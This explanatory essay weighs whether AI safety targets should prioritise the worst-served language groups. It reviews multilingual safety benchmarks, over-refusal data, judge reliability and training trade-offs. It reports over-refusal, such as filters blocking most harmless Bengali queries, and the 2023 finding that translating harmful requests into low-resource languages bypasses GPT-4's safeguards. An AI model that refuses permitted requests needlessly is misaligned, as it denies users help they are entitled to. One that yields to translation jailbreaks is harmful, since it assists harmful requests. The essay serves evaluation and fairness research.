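# Should AI safety targets protect the worst-served users even at a cost to average performance?

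## What a safety target is and who the worst-served users are

A safety target is the standard that a developer trains or tests a model to meet. It can require a large language model to be safe on average across the languages its users write in, or to be safe in the language where it does worst. The choice of target can change which version of a model the developer releases, because a version that is slightly less safe on average may be safer in the language where the alternative does worst.

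Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, list the average and lowest harmlessness scores of four older models across ten languages, using results from an early benchmark (a standard set of test prompts). ChatGPT had the highest average, 85.56, but its lowest score was 62.6, in Bengali. Google's PaLM-2 averaged 82.17, and its lowest score was 70.1, in Japanese. A developer choosing by average score would pick ChatGPT, while one choosing by lowest score would pick PaLM-2. PaLM-2 scores 15.5 points higher than ChatGPT in Bengali and 1.3 higher in Hindi, but lower in the other eight languages, including by 9.3 points in English and 13.5 in Chinese. The worst-served group is therefore whichever group has the lowest score on the measure in use, and it can differ between models.

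### How testers produce a safety score

Testers translate a set of harmful requests into each language and put them to the model. A judge, usually a second language model with written grading instructions, marks each answer as safe or unsafe. The unsafe response rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers in a harmful way. If the judge marks 30 of 300 Swahili answers as unsafe, the rate for Swahili is 10%. Many papers call this the jailbreak success rate (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training) or the attack success rate. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) defines the attack success rate as the proportion of harmful responses to harmful requests.

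That one number depends on a good deal of judgement. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 61 model configurations 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. They ran each prompt ten times because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Their judge, GPT-5.2, graded answers from 5 (a safe refusal) down to 1 (unsafe), and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe. Two of them graded 300 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on safe or unsafe in 93% to 97% of cases. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali. For the other foreign languages, the graders relied on Google Translate, which makes the check less direct for Swahili and Javanese, where a fault in the judge would matter a lot. In the multi-country exercise behind *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026),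 human annotators also rated the answers, and their ratings overrode the model judge's wherever the two differed.

The unsafe response rate is flawed as a target because a model that refuses every request scores zero. Testers therefore also need harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Refusing such a prompt is called over-refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measures over-refusal in each language as the share of "benign minimal pairs", harmless prompts worded as closely as possible to harmful ones, that a model refuses on safety grounds. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, includes a harmless control set for the same purpose.

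Unless over-refusal (the blocking of harmless requests) is measured, a bad safeguard can look like a good one. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes a type of filter that blocks text which is statistically unfamiliar to the model, on the assumption that attacks look unusual. Ordinary Bengali looks unusual too, and such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries. Yet only five of the 27 safety benchmarks reviewed in the paper measured over-refusal systematically.

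Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports both unsafe responses and over-refusals. Anthropic tested harmful and harmless prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages, which did not include Bengali or Swahili. With no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), the unsafe response rate was 5.33% and the over-refusal rate was zero. With the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat product, the unsafe response rate fell to 0.47% and the over-refusal rate rose to 0.34%. That looks like a very good trade-off, although part of the 5.33% reflects a strict judge, because some flagged answers discouraged drug use but included procedural detail on safer use. The overall rates combine all seven languages, so they don't show whether the extra refusals fell evenly on speakers of Korean, Hindi and English.

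A score becomes a target when someone sets a required level for it. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, does this in its AILuminate benchmark, which uses 24,000 prompts per language. The top grade, "Excellent", requires that fewer than 0.1% of a model's responses violate the benchmark's standard. The lower grades compare the model with a reference system. "Good", for example, means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as that system. The scale counts only violations, so refusing harmless questions doesn't lower a model's grade. MLCommons has published results for English and French.

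### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has a lot of text and preference data to train on, and a low-resource language has little. Preference data are records of which of two answers a rater thought better, and developers use them to teach a model what to say and what to refuse. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. It classifies English, Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese and Czech as high-resource, Malay and Bengali as low-resource, and Arabic, Korean, Thai, Hungarian and Serbian as in between.

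The label describes data and is a poor guide to the number of people affected. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, many times more than Czech. Mustafa and Wu also point out that a language can lack training text, safety tests, or research institutions able to build such tests, and that these shortages do not always occur together. A shortage of tests can make a model look better than it is. In the scores that Yong and colleagues reprinted, Llama-2's lowest is 63.5, just above ChatGPT's 62.6, but Llama-2 has no score for Bengali, ChatGPT's worst language.

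### Three meanings of "worst served"

People who want to help "the worst-served users" may mean different groups. They may mean the users whom the model protects least from harmful answers, which the unsafe response rate measures, or those whose harmless requests it refuses most often, which is called over-refusal. They may also mean the people who are worst off in life generally, through poverty, illness or isolation, but no test of a model measures that.

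Take an invented user, Nasrin, a well-paid surgeon in Dhaka who writes to a model in Bengali. Suppose the model behaves as follows.

| Language | Unsafe response rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 12% | 3% |
| Thai | 6% | 15% |
| English | 2% | 4% |

Nasrin belongs to the least protected group, but that group also gets the fewest needless refusals, and she is better off in life than many people who write in English. A developer who wants to protect the least protected users will work on Bengali, while one who wants to reduce needless refusals will start with Thai. For a developer who cares most about people who are worst off in life, language is a rough guide at best, because an unemployed man with heavy debts may be writing in English.

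In real models too, the first two meanings can identify different users as worst served. Mustafa and Wu note that in the *LinguaSafe* results, Claude was less vulnerable in Arabic and Thai than in English, but more likely to treat harmless requests in those two languages as dangerous. Deciding whether Arabic speakers are better or worse served than English speakers therefore requires a judgment about how many refusals are as bad as one harmful answer.

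Users who are disadvantaged in general do often get worse service, though. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that every model tested did worse for users with less education or weaker English, and worst for users with both. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users.

The same answer can serve two people unequally. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) gives the example of a response that is harmless to most people but a serious health risk to a user who is pregnant or has alcohol use disorder. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Safe for Whom?*. They collected three leading models' answers to common questions about health and money, and professionals in those fields wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A model judge then scored each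 answer twice, once for a generic user and once for the person in the profile. Answers that scored 5 out of 7 ("safe") for the generic user scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. Adding some of the user's circumstances to the prompt did not fully close the gap. The researchers did not check their judge against human experts at scale, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The result still suggests that a target broken down by language alone will miss some of the people most at risk, such as users in a mental-health crisis, who are found in every language group.

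### Harm to the user and harm to other people

An unsafe answer may hurt the person who receives it, as with bad medical advice or encouragement to self-harm, or it may help that person hurt somebody else. Most safety scores combine these two kinds of harm. For example, the twelve hazard categories of *AILuminate* include suicide and self-harm, and specialised advice on health and money, alongside violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. Kempermann and colleagues propose treating harm to the recipient separately as "user welfare safety", which they define as how safe a model's advice is for an individual who acts on it, given that person's circumstances.

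The distinction between harm to users and harm to others matters for a target meant to help the worst served. If a model gives bad advice about an overdose in Bengali, the likely victim is a Bengali speaker, so the unsafe response rate gives some indication of how that group fares. If it explains in Bengali how to carry out an attack, the victims could be anyone, and the attacker could be using translation software rather than speaking Bengali. A high unsafe response rate on weapons prompts is therefore a poor measure of how badly a model treats speakers of the language, although it may be an excellent reason to fix the model's behavior in that language.

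*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites a related distinction from 2024 between unintentional risk, where an ordinary user happens to get an unsafe answer, and intentional risk, where someone tries to get one. The two distinctions only partly overlap, since a person in crisis who asks for a method of suicide is deliberately seeking an unsafe answer and is also the person in danger.

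Safeguards against harm to others can leave users worse off. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sent biology-related queries, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August 2026 update cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests.

### How researchers found the language gap

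Models learn most of their languages in pretraining, the first stage of training, from huge amounts of web text. Developers teach them what to refuse in later stages, using much smaller sets of examples that are mostly in English. A model may therefore be able to answer in a language it has hardly any practice refusing in.

In 2023 researchers began to show how poorly safety training in English carried over to other languages. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) describes an attack that required no technical skill, only running harmful English requests through Google Translate. Translating them into low-resource languages raised the chance of getting past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. According to the paper, about 1.2 billion people speak such languages. In the same month, *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced the benchmark behind the ChatGPT and PaLM-2 scores above.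 Its 2,800 prompts came from existing safety tests and covered 14 safety issues, and professional translators put them into nine other languages. On MultiJail, a 2024 benchmark that Zhang and colleagues later reused, harmful answers were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

Research on safety was mostly about English. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main venues for language technology. After discarding the 28% unrelated to the safety of language models, they counted 118 English-only papers in 2024 and 35 on other languages or several at once, compared with 6 and 1 in 2020. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English, and smaller languages appeared mostly in papers covering many languages.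 Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied. The survey found papers by searching abstracts for "safe" and "safety", so it will have missed some work, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Developers showed a similar pattern. Of the 24 top-ranked models in the survey that came with a technical report, 20 had wide multilingual support, but only 5 had developers who reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Models are no longer always more vulnerable in low-resource languages than in English. Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of their 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English.

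### The questions behind the choice

To choose between the two versions, a developer first needs to know how unevenly current models protect and serve speakers of different languages, and what must be given up to make the models safer in their weaker languages. The developer then needs a rule for combining the groups' scores into one target, and should know which rule is already built into the usual fairness metrics and training methods.

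The moral questions come next. Do the worst off have a claim to priority, and how strong is it? Can it be right to reduce safety in a strong language when no weaker one gains? Is it acceptable for many users to lose a little so that a few escape serious harm? Attackers can pick whichever language is weakest, so the developer also has a reason besides fairness to care about the minimum. The final question is which target the arguments and evidence together support.

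## How unevenly models protect and serve different languages

Models treat languages unequally, but the pattern differs so much between models that a language's resource level is a poor guide to how well a given model serves it. In the largest recent measurement, Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million answers from 61 configurations of 16 models. The models come from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), and most are the smaller, cheaper ones in their family. Each model was run at up to four settings that control how random its answers are.

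Averaged over the ten languages, unsafe response rates ranged from 2.3% for one Claude configuration to 28.1% for one Grok configuration.

### Separating a weak model from a hard prompt

An unsafe response rate doesn't show why a model fails in a language. Its safeguards may be weak there, the language may be hard for every model, or some of the translated prompts may be faulty. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing for scoring people who answer questions of different difficulty. Each model configuration is a test-taker, each prompt is a question, and a safe answer counts as correct. Their equation is:

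P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The chance of a safe answer depends on how far the model's safety exceeds the prompt's difficulty. Safety is the model's general level (θ) plus an adjustment for how much better or worse it does in this language than in English (δ). Difficulty is how hard the prompt is in English (β), plus how much harder the language makes all prompts for all models (γ), plus any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language (τ). The multiplier α is larger for prompts that more sharply separate safe models from unsafe ones. The function σ turns the result into a probability, which is 50% when safety and difficulty are equal.

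With α at the study's average of 2.72, a model whose safety exceeds the difficulty by one unit answers safely 94% of the time. If a language adds half a unit of difficulty, the rate falls to 80%.

The data alone cannot show whether a language is itself hard or the prompts all happen to be hard in it. The researchers therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held τ close to zero for them, which fixes the scale for the rest. Because those 40 are only roughly equivalent across languages, the split between these two causes is less certain than the raw rates.

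After allowing for the general effect of each language, 44% of the remaining prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. For the other seven languages, the share ranged from 17% to 27%. The prompts with the largest τ values were often about physical crimes such as theft and weapons offences.

Some of those large values come from translation errors in the test. The Bengali translation turned a request to "hot-wire" a car into a request to warm it up, and the judge counted only 43% of the answers as safe. Another translation turned a prompt about selling drugs to children into a question about selling medicine. Native speakers rated 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 11% of them. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translations seriously distort the results for a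 few prompts and leave most of the comparison intact.

### When English comes last

English was the least safe language in 22 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Across the Grok configurations, the unsafe response rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often showed the expected pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

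Grok does not appear to have looked safer in Bengali because it misunderstood the requests. Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of its answers in the three low-resource languages, and removing those answers changed the rates by less than one percentage point. The reversal also appeared on a second benchmark, in 22 of 53 configurations, which makes it less likely that it arose only because the prompts were written in English and work best in it. However, eight GPT configurations joined the list of those showing the reversal, and eight Grok ones dropped out. There is therefore better evidence that some models are least safe in English than there is about which models those are.

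The count of 22 also overstates the independent evidence, because a model tested at four settings behaves much the same each time. With each model counted once, English came last in six of 16. Nobody has yet explained the mechanism.

Developers should measure a model's safety in each language before choosing which to work on. A team that assumed Grok was weakest in Bengali would have put its effort into the safest of those four languages.

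### What safety training costs people with harmless requests

A model may be safe in a language partly because it answers everything in that language more cautiously, which an unsafe response rate doesn't show. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured how much safety training reduces a model's usefulness in English and five other languages. They used harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Two versions of the same model answered each prompt, one with its safety training and one with its tendency to refuse removed. GPT-5-mini then compared the helpfulness of the two answers.

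The Safety Cost is how often the version without safety training wins. Ties count as half a win for each side, so 50% means the two versions are equally helpful, and a higher figure means safety training made the model less helpful.

The researchers tested four open models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 100 prompts from each of three over-refusal benchmarks in every language. They also measured unsafe response rates on the 315 harmful prompts that Zhang and colleagues used. Each cell below gives the Safety Cost, then the unsafe response rate, both in percent.

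| Language | Llama-3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma-3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1 / 7.9 | 28.4 / 6.7 | 17.5 / 5.4 | 57.4 / 6.7 |
| Chinese | 44.1 / 12.7 | 34.0 / 4.4 | 33.6 / 7.9 | 55.6 / 3.5 |
| Vietnamese | 51.9 / 16.2 | 40.0 / 9.2 | 37.6 / 8.3 | 47.0 / 7.9 |
| Arabic | 54.7 / 15.2 | 41.4 / 3.2 | 36.9 / 8.3 | 44.1 / 7.0 |
| Korean | 53.9 / 12.7 | 40.6 / 6.0 | 37.6 / 5.7 | 43.8 / 10.2 |
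| Thai | 48.9 / 8.9 | 40.9 / 3.2 | 38.6 / 3.5 | 45.0 / 6.7 |

Yoon and colleagues write that non-English users "consistently" bear a higher cost, but their figures support this for only two of the four models. The average cost for the five other languages is 19.3 points higher than for English in Gemma-3 and 10.9 points higher in Qwen2.5. The difference is only 0.6 points in Llama-3.3, and in Qwen3 the average for the other languages is 10.3 points lower than for English.

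Some languages get both weaker protection and a larger loss of usefulness, which the researchers call a double penalty. Vietnamese has a higher unsafe response rate and a higher Safety Cost than English in three of the four models. Arabic and Korean each have both in two models, and Chinese has both in one. The differences vary in size. Llama-3.3 gave 51 unsafe answers in Vietnamese and 25 in English, while Gemma-3 gave 18 in Korean and 17 in English.

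Some of the lost usefulness comes from refusals. On the hardest set of harmless prompts, Gemma-3 refused 53% in Vietnamese and 22% in English. Refusals explained much less of the loss on the other two sets, where both versions usually answered. When the judge preferred one answer there, it was most often because it gave more usable steps or covered more of the question, a difference that a test counting only refusals would miss.

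These results call for caution because the judge was told to prefer fuller answers and ignore safety policy, so the study doesn't credit a sensible warning or a deliberate omission, and because no native speakers checked the judge's choices in Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese checked about 100 comparisons. When both the speaker and the judge picked a winner, they agreed 88% to 93% of the time.

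The version without safety training is also a stand-in. Developers rarely release such versions, so the researchers edited the weights of copies of the finished models. The edit removes an internal signal that is strong for harmful prompts and weak for harmless ones, and without it the model seldom refuses. The edit can also do other damage. Gemma-3's average score on ordinary multilingual tests fell from 66.0 to 62.2. Gemma-3's Safety Cost is below 50% in every language, even Thai, which means the judge preferred the safety-trained version overall. The differences in Safety Cost between languages are therefore more informative than the levels.

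Yoon and colleagues tested whether the edit had caused those differences. On requests that don't sound dangerous, Gemma-3's average gap shrank from 19.3 points to 6.2, and Qwen2.5's disappeared. This is good evidence that most of the gap comes from safety training. When they compared only answers of similar length, the gaps on dangerous-sounding prompts fell to 13.3 and 8.0 points, so longer answers account for some of the effect.

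They also further trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model that had only been pretrained, one with 20,000 English safety examples and the other with ordinary examples in their place. As in the larger Qwen3, the safety examples had the largest negative effect in English. This supports using the stand-in for Qwen3, but they did not check it for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, the models with the clearest disadvantage for other languages.

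The Qwen3 results are the hardest of the four to interpret. The researchers attribute the model's low cost outside English to safeguards failing to activate. That explanation fits Korean, where the unsafe response rate is 10.2%, but not Thai, where the rate is the same as in English. The paper also gives a second set of Qwen3 figures, in which the cost is higher in Thai than in English, so the Qwen3 column deserves the least weight.

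### Filters that hide the gap, and languages where it remains large

More recent commercial models can appear to have no gap. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, using a benchmark of harmful requests based on government rules and company policies. A refusal earned 1 point, a partial or evasive answer half a point, and full compliance none. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 in English and across all four languages.

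Those two scores don't measure the models' own behavior, because a filter on each company's service blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The filters still protect anyone who uses the models through those services, but the researchers did not measure how often they block harmless requests.

The other 12 models scored on average 0.03 lower across all four languages than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53, while two DeepSeek models scored 0.03 higher across the four languages than in English. These figures understate the gap between English and the other languages because the four-language score includes English. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores imply an average of about 0.49 in the other three. Those three languages all have plenty of training data, so the benchmark provides little evidence about languages such as Bengali or Swahili.

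In smaller open models, large safety gaps remain in African languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts, then reworded them as people in their communities would ask them.

The researchers examined the models' internal activity rather than counting unsafe answers, because they consider AI judges unreliable in these languages. They compared a model's activity on harmful and harmless English prompts to find a signal associated with refusal, then measured how much of that signal appeared when the harmful prompts were in another language. In nearly every combination of model and language, it was less than 10% of the English signal, and in some it was negative. The exception was Swahili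 in a Llama model, at about 27%.

The models were also very unlikely to start an answer with a standard refusal phrase, with an average probability of 1.05% for the translated prompts and 1.15% for the rewritten ones. Native speakers found that many outputs repeated the prompt, switched language or broke down into garbled text, especially in Twi and Amharic, so the lack of refusals doesn't mean that all the answers were harmful. Some were plainly unsafe, though. A Mistral model gave a fluent Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request, so poor understanding of the language can't explain every failure. Oppong and colleagues did not test larger models, which may behave differently.

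### Judges that are less reliable in some languages

Most of these comparisons rely on a model to judge which answers are unsafe. If that judge makes more mistakes in one language, it can create a false gap or hide a real one. Suppose a model's true unsafe response rate is 5% in both English and Swahili, and the judge catches every unsafe answer but also wrongly flags 1% of the safe English answers and 6% of the safe Swahili ones. The measured rates will be about 6% for English and 11% for Swahili.

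Zhang and colleagues compared three judges on 9,450 answers. The judges disagreed on 16% of the Javanese prompts and 7% of the Italian ones about whether an answer was safe. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge raised one GPT-4o-mini configuration's unsafe response rate from 6.6% to 9.7%, a change as large as many of the gaps between languages. The two human graders agreed with GPT-5.2 on every Swahili answer they read, but they read only 30, and used Google Translate to do so.

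In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a specialised judge, against human labels on about 30 answers per language. It met their 80% standard in English, Chinese and Korean, with exactly 80% in Korean, but missed it in Swahili. The human labels for Swahili were themselves based on answers translated back into English. Three other judges failed the standard in Korean.

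The same researchers then showed that a judge can detect a real change but overstate its size. They trained a small multilingual model on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. Afterwards, the judge flagged 17.9% of the model's Korean answers to harmful prompts, up from 5.2%, with no clear change in English. A developer who retested only in English would have missed the problem. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. Each found a rise, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the one the judge had measured. The judge also flagged more Korean answers to harmless prompts than before, which suggests that the retrained model's style accounted for part of the measured increase.

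A more capable judge doesn't necessarily help every language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested three harm-detection models in eleven languages, measuring how often each rated a hateful statement as more harmful than a harmless look-alike (50% is chance). Two of the authors work for a company that builds such systems. In nine languages, the average rose from 65% for a small model to 81% for a larger one from the same family. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 54%. Detecting hate speech is not these models' main task, so they may do better at judging a chatbot's answers. The result is still a reason not to trust a judge's Arabic scores merely because it works well in Spanish.

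### Why a minimum is harder to measure than a mean

Even with a perfect judge, test results vary by chance, so the lowest score in a group is often low partly because of bad luck.

Suppose a model's true unsafe response rate is exactly 5% in each of ten languages, and testers use 315 prompts per language. The standard error, or typical size of the chance error in each result, is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 315, which is about 1.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten results will be on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. The worst-looking language will therefore show a rate of about 6.9% on average, even though the true rate is the same in all ten.

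The average is much easier to measure. Its standard error across the ten languages is only about 0.4 points, and it is as likely to be too low as too high. The worst score tends to look worse than it should, and this bias grows as testers add languages. With 20 equally safe languages, the worst would show about 7.3%. A developer following maximin, the rule that judges each version by its worst-off group, could therefore make a model look worse by testing it in more languages. Using four times as many prompts halves the bias and lowers the worst score among ten languages to about 5.9%.

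Real errors are not fully independent, because Zhang and colleagues used the same 315 prompts in every language, and a model that fails on a prompt in Thai may well fail on it in Korean. Errors shared by all languages move the scores up or down together, so they widen the gap less than independent errors would.

The measured gap between the best and worst languages has the same bias. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, ten languages with the same true error rate of 10% showed an average gap of 9.2 points with 100 test cases each, and 4.6 points with 400 each. A common way to estimate the margin of error is to resample the data many times. When the true gap was 10 points, intervals calculated this way should have contained it 95% of the time but did so only 64% to 76% of the time.

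One recommended check is to shuffle the results at random among the languages many times and record the gap each time. This shows how large a gap chance alone would produce, and testers can report how far the real gap exceeds it. Testers also need enough cases. If the baseline error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is 10 points higher, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. A developer can also use one set of prompts to find the worst language and a fresh set to measure its error rate, which removes the bias that comes from picking a language partly because its score was unlucky.

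### How the choice of groups changes who comes last

Even with reliable scores, which users are worst served depends on what testers measure and how they group users. In the results from Yoon and colleagues, Thai has Gemma-3's lowest unsafe response rate but also its highest Safety Cost, so Thai speakers are the best served of the six groups on the first measure and the worst served on the second. In Llama-3.3, Vietnamese ranks last on protection and Arabic ranks last on usefulness. In Qwen3, Korean ranks last on protection and English ranks last on usefulness.

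In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the larger Qwen3Guard model wrongly flagged 19.9% of harmless statements in Hindi written in Latin letters, the lowest rate of any language they tested. But it also missed 77.1% of the hateful statements, the highest rate of any language. The model seems to have flagged few statements because it recognised little hateful content, so its low rate of wrongful flags doesn't show that it served these users well.

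This example also depends on treating Latin-script Hindi as its own group. Many people type Hindi that way, and a test that used only Devanagari, the usual script, would not measure how well a model serves them. Similarly, if testers merge Bengali, Swahili and Javanese into a single low-resource group, good results in one language can mask bad results in another.

Dividing users into smaller groups helps only while each group has enough test cases. The 315 prompts that Zhang and colleagues used cover 18 types of harm. If the prompts were split evenly, each type would have 17 or 18 in each language, and a single answer would change that type's unsafe response rate by almost six percentage points.

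## What it costs to make weaker languages safer

In most experiments so far, training a model to be safer in languages other than English has made it safer in English too. The drawbacks were weaker general ability, such as in mathematics, and more refusals of harmless requests, often in the languages the training was meant to help. The size of these drawbacks depends heavily on the method.

### Safety data in 44 languages

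The most detailed figures come from MSafeTemp, a collection of more than a million safety prompts that researchers at ETH Zurich released in October 2026 with *How I Aligned Your Model*. Well-trained models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so the researchers had a model replace the harmful words with a labelled slot, such as "illicit substance", translate the rest of the sentence, and then fill the slot in the target language. Filling the slot with harmful words produces a request that a model should refuse, and filling it with harmless words produces a nearly identical request that it should answer. Some prompts also have a version that names a local group, event or institution.

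The training prompts were developed from 2,000 English prompts and cover 44 languages. A separate test set, built from 200 prompts in the HarmBench benchmark, covers 60 languages. Safety experts who together spoke 11 of the languages agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels they checked but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Some refusals counted as errors in these tests may therefore be reasonable.

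The tests on existing models suggest that a model can rarely give unsafe answers and rarely refuse harmless prompts across many languages. Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of the translated HarmBench prompts and refused 3.5% of the harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B was equally safe but refused 31.8%. On a second test set, Qwen3.5-27B refused 17.0% of harmless prompts, so its low refusal rate depends partly on the questions.

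### What two stages of training changed

The researchers then trained several finished models on their data. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. About 10% of the data for this stage was refusals of harmful requests, and about 16% was answers to harmless ones. The remaining 73.5% was general instruction data, such as ordinary questions and tasks, which helps a model keep its other skills.

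The second stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. The model itself wrote most of these answers. For Apertus-8B, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs came from harmless prompts, so this stage mainly taught the model to stop refusing them.

The table gives the results before training and after both stages, in percent. The safety figures are for HarmBench. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics in English.

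| Measure | Olmo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, all languages | 21.5 → 2.9 | 15.9 → 2.0 | 10.3 → 1.4 |
| Unsafe responses, English | 1.3 → 0.3 | 9.9 → 0.2 | 5.5 → 0.9 |
| Over-refusal, all languages | 2.7 → 19.8 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 10.3 → 6.3 |
| Over-refusal, English | 10.3 → 10.1 | 6.4 → 5.8 | 20.8 → 6.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.1 → 62.3 | 72.0 → 63.6 | 61.6 → 61.7 |
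| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.0 → 76.2 | 84.0 → 68.5 | 63.3 → 51.4 |

Protecting other languages did not appear to make the models worse for English speakers on either safety measure. All three models gave fewer unsafe answers in English, and their English over-refusal rates fell or stayed about the same, though those rates have margins of error of several points.

Olmo's extra refusals went to speakers of other languages. In Swahili, the trained model gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of harmful requests, down from 20.3%, but it refused 45.1% of harmless requests worded like harmful ones, up from 0.3%. Whether Swahili speakers gain overall depends on how often they send each kind of request and how much worse an unsafe answer is than a needless refusal.

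The average can also improve while one language becomes less safe. Olmo's unsafe response rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after training, which made Amharic its worst language. Before training, its worst language was Korean, at 38.6%. A developer who looks only at the average or the worst language's rate would see an improvement and miss the increase in Amharic.

The clearest loss for English speakers is in mathematics, where Llama's score fell by 15.5 points, Apertus's by 11.9 and Olmo's by 6.8. Other abilities changed less consistently. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Olmo's score rose from 58.5 to 66.7 while Llama's fell from 72.4 to 60.6.

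Developers don't need safety data in every language to get the safety gains. In the 16 test languages absent from the training data, Llama's unsafe response rate on translated prompts fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, close to the 2.0% it reached in the languages it was trained on.

### Why the losses may be avoidable

These results come from one training recipe, and a different recipe might reduce performance less. The ETH Zurich researchers suggest that the quality of the general instruction data may explain the large drop in mathematics. They also blame the first stage for changing the models' weights too aggressively. A finished model has already been trained by its developer in mathematics and other skills, and further training on different examples can undo some of that.

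The appendices to *How I Aligned Your Model* give some support to this explanation. They include results for models that had only been through pretraining and were then trained on the safety data without the general data. After the first stage, Olmo's mathematics score had risen from 75.4 to 80.8 and Qwen3.5's from 85.1 to 89.5. A newer version of Apertus fell from 67.6 to 66.8 with the safety data alone, but to 58.0 when the general data was included. The general data therefore seems to have caused most of the drop in that model.

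That evidence is suggestive at best. A model fresh from pretraining has less skill to lose than a finished one, and the original Apertus lost about five points in mathematics when trained on the safety data alone. Its general knowledge score also fell, from 60.1 to 52.6.

Training another copy of each finished model on the general data alone would directly test whether the safety examples lowered its scores. If Llama's mathematics score still fell by 15 points, the safety examples would not be the cause.

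Such a control run matters for the safety figures as well, because fine-tuning on harmless data can change how safe a model is. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on 1,000 harmless examples in one of nine languages. After training in Portuguese, one Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. Training the same model in English barely changed its behavior in English. In the smallest Qwen model, compliance fell for almost every language, perhaps because the model had become worse at answering. Across all 357 models, changes in safety did not consistently follow changes in general ability. A developer therefore can't assume that a change in safety after multilingual training came from the safety examples.

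### The missing comparison on equal budgets

Testing whether helping weak languages makes a model worse in strong ones would take more than even a perfect control run. A developer would need to train two copies of a model on the same general data and the same number of safety examples. One copy would get all its safety examples in English, and the other would get them spread over many languages. If the second copy did worse in English, the difference would show how much English speakers lose when the safety examples are divided among languages.

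This comparison appears to be missing from published safety research, but *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) makes a similar one for mathematics. The study kept the number of training problems fixed and replaced some of the English ones with translations, for example into Russian. Training on the mixed set transferred mathematical skill to other languages better than training on the same number of English problems. Safety may not transfer in the same way, but the same design would work for studying it.

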